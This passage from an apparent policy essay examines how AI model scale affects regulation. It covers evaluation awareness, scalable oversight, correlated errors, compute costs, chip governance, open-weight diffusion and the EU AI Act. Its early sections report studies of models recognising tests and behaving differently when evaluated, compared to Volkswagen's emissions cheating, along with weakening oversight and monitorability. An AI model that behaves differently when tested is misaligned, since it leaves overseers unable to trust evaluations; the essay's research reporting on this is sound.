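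*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) provides the main evidence that size matters. It covers 15 models from four families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Rather than questioning the models, the researchers looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished tests from real use. The pattern was generally clearer in larger models. However, the main analysis left out the Qwen family, whose larger models did not show this increase. The researchers attributed the exception to possible earlier exposure to test questions.

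Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen again, used the same test questions on 11 models, and found no consistent trend. In Qwen 2.5, the score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the questions and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

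A model also may not be able to use the information in an internal pattern. The Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had the highest internal score in its family, but when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test, it answered correctly less than half the time.

Size may change how models recognise tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters to explain their judgments about whether they were being tested. For models below 5 billion, over 90% of the reasons concerned superficial features, such as a multiple-choice layout or obviously invented names. For the largest, about 60% did, and about 35% concerned the purpose of the question or a known test. If this trend continues in larger models, making a test look less like an exam will do less to hide that it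 is a test. But the evidence is thin, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Frontier models recognise tests fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real use, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each closed-model family did best, but newer models differ in training as well as size. The ability also extends beyond frontier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined, the smallest with 7 billion parameters, distinguish internally between tests and real use.

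Researchers also disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that such remarks had little effect. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

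### Why unreliable tests matter more than any single harm

Most rules for frontier models depend on testing. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few governments are turning some of these practices into law. A typical framework requires a company to test whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if it does.

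When a model memorises more text, a test shows the increase and lawmakers can tighten the privacy rule. But if the tests themselves are wrong, regulators lack reliable information about biological weapons, hacking and every other danger at once, and lowering a threshold does not help. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

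Carmaking offers a precedent for products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The European Union did not need to replace its rules in response. It kept its emission limits and still approved cars before sale, but later required tests on real roads as well.

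AI regulators could try the same thing by testing models on records of real work. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had built, while an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently during tests. If models could detect even realistic tests and changed their behaviour as a result, the governance problem would change in kind. Governments would need a rule that did not depend on observed behaviour, such as a limit on which systems any model may control.

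Monitoring models during use could partly make up for weaker tests, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Can weaker supervisors check stronger models?

Many safety plans assume that people, or AI systems they already trust, can check the work of a more capable model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight, the research on this problem, as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In one procedure, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. In another, a model criticises its own work to help the supervisor find mistakes.

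In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on the answers of a much smaller model, about as capable as GPT-2. Many of those answers were wrong. The training method let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers when they differed from the smaller model's, and it performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. GPT-4 therefore did better than the model supervising it, but the weak supervision still failed to bring out much of its ability.

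Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful supervision falls as the gap in ability widens. The study treats supervision as a game and gives each side an Elo rating, the system used in chess. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. The estimates for supervision at a gap of 400 are:

| Supervision game | Estimated success |
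|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures apply when supervisors work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, and that model then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Success falls further when the supervised systems are stronger.

Debate succeeds more than five times as often as wargames, so the choice of procedure and task matters a great deal. The estimates also concern ability rather than size, and AI supervisors can become larger too. If the supervisor and the supervised model both improve, the gap between them will not necessarily widen. Human supervisors do not improve as models do, so rules that require a person to approve a model's decisions are the most vulnerable. People can still approve work they can no longer judge, and hiring more people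 who cannot judge it would not fix this problem.

### Consistent and scattered errors

A supervisor's task also depends on what sort of mistakes a model makes. Suppose someone asks a model the same multiple-choice question 30 times. If it wrongly answers B every time, its error is consistent. If it wavers between A, B and C, its errors are scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

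error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the scattered part. Incoherence ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, where its mistakes are entirely scattered.

The group tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on exam questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. How long a model reasoned seemed to matter more than its size. Across all the models tested, errors were more scattered on questions that took longer reasoning. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly equally scattered errors at a given length of reasoning, even though the larger ones gave more correct answers.

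A model's scattered error can fall even as its incoherence rises, because incoherence is the scattered share of total error. If total error falls from 40 to 20 while incoherence rises from 50% to 60%, the scattered part falls from 20 to 12.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of very capable models to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be partly reassuring, but scattered failures are harder to find in tests. If a model fails once in a thousand runs, a tester who runs it 300 times has only a 26% chance of seeing the failure. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs. Regulators could adjust by requiring more runs, and they could extend accident liability to AI systems. Negligence law eventually proved inadequate for industrial injuries, but the number of AI accidents will depend on how widely people use the models as well as on model size.

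### Many services, one model

Products built on the same model share its flaws, as Bommasani's group warned in 2021, and testing one product at a time may not reveal the danger. Suppose ten lenders each use software that wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If the ten programs err independently, almost nobody is wrongly rejected by all ten. If the lenders all use the same model in the same way, all ten reject the same 5% of good applicants. Each lender's error rate is 5% in both cases, so an inspector who checked the lenders one by one would see no difference.

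Buying from different suppliers may help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues likewise found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. This also makes AI supervision less reliable, because an AI supervisor may overlook mistakes it would have made itself.

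Banking regulators have faced a similar problem, and responded mostly by adjusting and extending existing regulation. Before 2008, many banks held similar investments based on American mortgages. Each bank could look safe on its own, but when house prices fell, they lost money together. Regulators then required the most important international banks to hold extra capital worth 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets, and made more use of stress tests that put many banks through the same hypothetical crisis. Since 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also let financial regulators oversee technology companies that many banks depend on.

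One bank's failure can cause another's because banks lend to one another, whereas services that share an AI model fail together, so the remedies differ. The model's developer can repair all the services at once. A bank can absorb losses with capital, but the nearest equivalent for a company that depends on a model is a backup from another supplier, which may share the same errors.

Dependence does not require a large model. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The damage was widespread because so many organisations used the same product.

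| Effect of size | Risk | Strength of the evidence | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | Memorised text | Strong up to 6 billion parameters, but from older models | Adjustment, with an extension to give auditors access to training text |
| Smooth growth | Political persuasion | Strong, but the gains are small and later training matters more | Extension |
| Smooth growth | Similar errors in different models | Moderate, since the models also differ in other ways | Extension |
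| Smooth growth, on the hardest questions only | Scattered errors | Weak, with a noisy trend | Adjustment or extension |
| No dependence on size | Number of documents needed to poison a model | Strong from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, untested beyond | Adjustment or extension |
| No dependence on size | Many services relying on one supplier | Strong that it can happen without a large model, from cases outside AI | Extension |
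| Possible change in kind | Models recognising tests | Good that frontier models can do it, conflicting on whether size is the cause | Extension to realistic tests, or replacement if those fail |
| Possible change in kind | Supervisors weaker than the model | Moderate for gaps in ability, little on size alone | Replacement where people can no longer judge the work |

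## What does the cost of scale do to who can build and who can regulate?

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the cost keeps rising. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That spending covers serving customers as well as training. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run.

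Meanwhile, reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce a model of who gains when training becomes more efficient.

### The access effect and the performance effect

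In the model, money buys compute and compute buys performance:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, b is the training compute in FLOP, and p is the model's performance, such as its loss. The function f_h describes how much compute a dollar buys, and f_a describes algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time. The access effect is that a given performance costs less each year, so more people can achieve it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders are still the first to build models with new abilities.

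Recent estimates give a sense of the speeds involved. Pilz and his co-authors cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. The 2024 study of algorithmic progress put efficiency gains at 2.8-fold a year. Together they make training to a fixed standard about four times cheaper each year. Suppose a new ability first appears in a model that cost $1 billion to train:

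| Years later | Cost of matching that model | Leader's effective compute at constant spending | Leader's effective compute if training compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $250 million | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | $63 million | 16 | 196 |
| 3 | $16 million | 64 | 2,744 |

A company with $50 million to spend could match the original model after a little over two years, and a university group with $1 million after about five. By the time the company caught up to that model, the leader would be far ahead. But to increase its compute fivefold each year, the leader would have to spend about 3.5 times as much each year, even with better chips. Two years after its $1 billion run, it would need to spend $12.5 billion on a run.

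The table probably understates how long small builders must wait. Many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, and leading companies now keep their methods secret. If efficiency grows only 1.9-fold a year, as Patel and Han's experiments on small models suggest, the company with $50 million waits three years instead of two.

Some real followers have nevertheless been much quicker. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150 and used about 11 times as much compute, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Part of the explanation may be that followers can train on the answers of stronger systems, whereas in the basic version of the model everyone builds alone.

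The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task can only get so good. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending on that task barely improves results, and everyone has caught up. Dangerous abilities may have a similar limit. If a model can already guide someone through making a known poison, a better model adds little to the danger, and the older model is no less dangerous once it becomes cheap.

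### The falling price of answers

Most people never train a model, so the cost of running one matters more to them. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. On average, the cost of a given score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

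Costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model has just reached a given score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors arrive. A reader objected that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be paying for some of the decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, still far faster than chips improve.

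### Chips as a regulatory lever

Large training runs have also given governments something new to regulate. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues compared compute with data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and a regulator may never find out. But a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Officials can find the data centre, count the chips and stop a company from buying more. They also have few suppliers to deal with. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest features.

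Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI has a physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Chips come fairly close for training a frontier model, but not for using a finished one, because the parameters are a file and running a copy takes a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it.

Governments cannot yet make full use of chips to regulate AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips, some of which are ready now. Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long, for billing. Software trained to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Counters built into the chips would be harder to cheat, but may take up to four years to develop and another four to spread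 widely. For now, regulators depend on the figures that developers report. Spreading training over many sites may also make chips less useful for regulation, a possibility that Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explores.

Ansari adds that the opportunity may not last, because chipmaking will not stay so concentrated forever.

### Market concentration and antitrust law

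High fixed costs have left many industries with only a few sellers. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners, for much the same reason that few companies train frontier models. US antitrust law allows a company to be large or even to have a monopoly, but it forbids winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. It also lets the government block mergers that would reduce competition.

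Pilz and colleagues describe several ways for a leader to stay dominant after its technical lead has faded. It can build its model into products that customers already use, benefit from economies of scale, or obstruct smaller competitors. Competition authorities have dealt with all of these before, but AI partnerships are harder for them to handle. In March 2025 the UK's competition authority decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI. Legislators who disliked that result could widen the legal definition of a merger, which would extend existing law.

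The market does not look like a settled monopoly either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume OpenAI had been handling for software developers in late March. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks this competition threatens the leaders less than it seems to, because their own models are becoming both better and cheaper to run.

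Antitrust law doesn't help, however, if the worry is that one company alone has a dangerous ability, because splitting the company would produce two companies with that ability. Competition policy and safety policy can conflict here, because a regulator can watch three developers more easily than thirty.

### Electricity and utility law

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that this is about double what they use today. It would take 114 one-gigawatt data centres running at full power all year to use that much. The total covers all kinds of data centres and uses of AI, so only part of it comes from training larger models.

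Before data centres, utility regulators handled other customers that use huge amounts of power in one place, such as aluminium smelters. The usual dispute is over who pays for new power lines if the customer leaves or uses less power than it promised. Ohio's regulator dealt with this in July 2025 by adjusting the ordinary price schedule of one utility, AEP Ohio. New data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need each month, whether or not they use it. A shortage of power stations or transmission lines could seriously harm other customers, but regulators would respond with the permits, prices and planning rules they already use.

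### Chip exports and arms-export rules

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them. It used a similar type of rule in the 1990s, when it required export licences for computers above a certain speed and raised the limit several times as ordinary machines got faster.

AI chips have exposed some gaps in the enforcement of export controls. Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale or whether a dealer has resold it through a third country. Arms dealers have evaded controls in the same ways for generations. Renting is a newer problem, because a foreign company can use chips in another country's data centre without any chip crossing a border. Governments could extend the rules to cloud services, as US officials have proposed.

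It is hard to say whether the controls have achieved much. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

Export controls are harder to apply to models than to chips. US rules generally exempt information that its owner has published. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but it left out open-weight ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. A licence requirement can work while a company keeps its parameters secret, but not after the company puts them on a public website, because anyone can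 then download them without going through an exporter.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first publicly available closed model that reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company released its parameters on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have had private models at these levels earlier, which would make the true gap longer.

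Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found the previous October. The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip take up to a year to match the frontier.

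### Is yesterday's frontier harder to govern than today's?

A handful of companies control the newest AI abilities. Regulators can inspect their models, and the companies can cut off a customer or withdraw a model from sale. Making companies test a model before release may take a new type of rule, but regulators would know which companies to apply it to.

Half a year later, people whom regulators cannot identify may be running an equally capable model on their own machines. They can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the model to break into a bank, but the police have to find them before it can be enforced.

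Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 repairs to security flaws in the Firefox browser. Such repairs can become public before users receive the update. The model used them to produce working attacks on six releases that people were still using, at roughly $1,000 each. If costs fell as quickly as they have on Roodman and Bye's tests, the same attack would cost about $77 a year later. Software companies can respond by sending out updates sooner. Where defenders can respond this way, the spread of an old ability calls only for an adjustment.

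Defense may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Dangerous models in this field also don't have to be large. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Regulators could not detect a project of that size by counting chips.

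The paper's main advice is to use the delay between an ability's first appearance and its spread. Leading developers would test for dangerous abilities and warn governments, which could then prepare defences with help from the developers' stronger models. For hacking, the delay is currently about half a year. If an ability favoured attackers so heavily that no preparation would help, governments would have to restrict its spread before anyone published a model that had it. That restriction would replace the present freedom to publish software with a different type of rule. Among the effects of cost, it is the best candidate for a qualitative change in governance.

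One country could not stop the release of open-weight models alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American releases would have stopped Ergo but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model about three months more advanced.

Growth in training compute plays a small part in spreading AI abilities. They spread because training gets more efficient and because some developers publish their models' parameters. If compute grew while algorithms and chip prices stayed the same, matching a given model would cost as much in five years as it does today. Frontier models would become even less affordable for small developers, and regulators would have fewer companies to watch.

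## Did large models make existing AI law obsolete?

People who believe that AI has outgrown the law often cite the European Union's AI Act. The usual account is that a large model made the Act out of date before it passed, which Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls incomplete. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and by December 2023 negotiators had added rules for models like the one behind it.

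The EU AI Act became law only in August 2024, so ChatGPT cannot have made an existing statute obsolete. But the Commission's proposal had a serious gap, and the way negotiators filled it is a good example of how legislators respond when a model doesn't fit their rules.

### Sorting AI systems by purpose

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product safety law, in which a product's intended purpose determines the requirements it must meet. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce ground. A company that sells the fabric for roads must follow a different European standard from one that sells the same fabric for dams.

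The proposal treated AI systems in the same way. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and classed others as high-risk, including marking exams, screening job applications and examining asylum claims. Companies providing systems for high-risk uses would have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Chatbots and a few other systems would have to make clear to people that they were dealing with AI, and everything else would be largely free of new duties. The Commission estimated that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*).

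In practice the provider chose the category, because "intended purpose" meant the use the provider described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The purpose also determined how much testing the provider had to do. A company selling software to sort CVs would have had to check whether it treated different groups of applicants fairly, but not whether it could write malware.

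A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in this sense. The same language model can sort CVs, mark essays and suggest recipes, and its developer need not mention any of these uses. A small firm that built a recruitment product on the model would have had to meet the high-risk duties for it, even though the firm had neither trained the model nor seen the training data. The developer, which knew far more about the model, would only have had to "cooperate, as appropriate".

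Boine and Rolnick attribute this gap to path dependence, the tendency of earlier decisions to shape later ones. The Commission settled on its approach in a white paper of February 2020, when public debate centred on biased software for predicting reoffending and on errors in face recognition. It kept this approach even though models without a single purpose had since become much better. Technology did not overtake the drafters, since OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the proposal.

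### How negotiators repaired the proposal

An EU law normally needs the approval of both the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member governments sit. Governments take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the chairing government, called the presidency, drafts compromise texts.

Under Slovenia's presidency in late 2021, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) made the gap official. It stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, so selling or using one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The explanatory passage, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, gave speech recognition, translation and question answering as examples.

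France reversed course in May 2022. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the new text deleted the exemption and covered general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. In that text, the Council of the EU (2022) called for "proportionate and tailored requirements" and a fair division of responsibility between companies that supply such systems and companies that build products on them.

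The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. It kept the French approach, but *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the Commission would decide later, after an impact assessment, how the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose systems. Both the French text and the Council's position were extensions, because they applied existing duties to more companies while keeping the list of high-risk uses at the centre. Kutterer points out that a developer could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, and recruiters could then ignore the terms and use the model anyway.

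Parliament's position of June 2023 added duties that did not depend on how a model would be used. Developers of foundation models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would have additional duties, such as publishing summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) notes that these duties fell on the companies providing the models, not on the people using them.

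Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after what Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon. Under the Act as it now stands, every provider of a general-purpose model must do four things:

- write technical documentation;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
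- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence have only the copyright and summary duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack.

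The December agreement counts as a partial replacement under the test used for *Carpenter*, because the original rules for high-risk uses survived alongside the new ones. In the proposal, a duty arose from a system's purpose, but under the agreement it can also arise from the model itself, before anyone has chosen a purpose for it. Enforcement changed too. In a 2023 note, the presidency told the Council of the EU that national authorities could go on supervising AI products, but that the rules for models needed a more centralised system, run by a new AI Office.

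Later steps have been milder. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained powers to demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people.

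The Omnibus negotiations also covered supervision. In its revised mandate from April, the Council of the EU (2026) discussed how the AI Office and national authorities should divide supervisory work when one company develops both a model and the product built on it.

| Step | What it changed | Type of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian text, November 2021 | Exempted general-purpose systems | None |
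| French text, May 2022 | Brought in systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes | Extension |
| Council position, December 2022 | Kept them in, with details to follow | Extension |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Proposed duties on models regardless of use | Replacement |
| Agreement, December 2023 | Created duties for all general-purpose models, stricter ones for some, and central enforcement | Replacement, for model developers only |
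| Start of duties in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 | Put the agreed rules into effect | Adjustment, in the form of staff and enforcement |
| Digital Omnibus, July 2026 | Moved deadlines and added a ban | Adjustment and extension |

### Adaptation or panic?

Uuk regards this history as a success. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit where Uuk heads European policy, warned about the gap in a consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In Uuk's view, ChatGPT made a known problem politically impossible to ignore, and the EU responded by revising the proposal and creating a body to keep the rules up to date.

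Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post hostile to the Act, reports a September 2025 interview in which Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged apocalyptic scenarios. He recalled that Parliament's and the Commission's terms were about to end and everyone wanted to pass a law quickly. According to the post, lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law when they could have started a separate, more careful process. Mazzini now doubts whether governments should regulate AI technology at all, and would have preferred to close specific legal gaps.

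The dates support part of each account. The Council had worked on general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT, so Uuk is right that legislators were not taken completely by surprise. But in that year they produced only an exemption and then an unfinished extension. Uuk describes the Slovenian text as an early hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, which reads too much into a clause that exempted it from every requirement. Mazzini is right that the rules now in force took shape in the twelve months after ChatGPT. Neither is neutral, since Uuk helped shape the general-purpose rules and Mazzini saw other people rewrite the original draft.

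Legal scholars disagree about whether the EU AI Act still makes sense as risk-based regulation, in which stricter duties apply to riskier uses. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it doesn't. Risk normally means the probability and severity of a particular harm, but a general-purpose model has no particular use from which to estimate either. The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market or society as a whole, which gives providers little idea of what to measure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, supported Ebers's research. Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, complains that the Act's growing number of definitions looks like "a legal monster".

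Kutterer sees an expansion of the risk-based approach, because some risks are not tied to any single use. The EU's Digital Services Act already had a similar structure, with basic duties for all online platforms and heavier ones for the very largest. In *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, Ojanen (2025) adds that the AI Act would have been severely outdated if it had left out general-purpose models.

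Ebers is right that the duties are vague, but some vagueness is unavoidable if they are to cover dangers that nobody has listed yet. The scholars are mostly arguing about what "risk-based" means. They agree that the original system could not assign a general-purpose model to a category and that legislators had to write a different trigger for its developer's duties.

### Was it size, generality or mass use?

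Generality, rather than size, caused the misfit with the 2021 proposal. A huge model that only forecast the weather would have fitted the proposal because it had one purpose, while a small language model that could both sort CVs and chat about recipes would not. The general-purpose systems in Slovenia's exemption included speech recognition and translation, neither of which requires an especially large model.

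Size mattered indirectly, by making general models useful enough to matter to legislators. Gstrein and colleagues cite the view of Bommasani's group that applying what a model has learned to new tasks makes foundation models possible, while scale makes them powerful. Someone could have tried to build a recruitment product on GPT-2, but it would have worked badly and few employers would have bought it. Developers have since built much smaller models with similar general ability to the larger ones, and these would have fitted the proposal no better.

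ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which made it politically difficult for governments to leave its underlying model unregulated. But the proposal would have had the same gap if ChatGPT had attracted only ten thousand users.

The final Act uses size directly only to decide which general-purpose models face the stricter duties. The basic duties depend on how general a model is.

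### Is law too slow for AI?

A broader version of the claim is that any law will fail because technology changes faster than legislators can respond. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, called this the pacing problem in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. He argued that the gap exists because many laws assume that society and technology will stay much as they are, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to change.

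Acting earlier has a different problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and change is hard. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought its most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early action may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

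The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma call for different remedies. If legislators were only slow, they could work faster, but if they also lack knowledge, working faster may lead them to pass the wrong law sooner. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse when they turn out to be mistaken.

For the AI Act, the gap between the Commission's proposal and the start of its enforcement powers over general-purpose models was 63 months. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, the compute used to train frontier models would have grown about 5,000-fold in that time. Over the same period, OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5 and then released several more versions within months of one another.

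Part of the delay was deliberate, however. Of the 63 months, negotiations took about 32, and 24 were transition periods that legislators granted so that companies and officials could prepare. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2021 proposal's drafters overlooked a kind of model that already existed, so the proposal did not fail because models changed too fast for them.

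### Does speed differ from scale?

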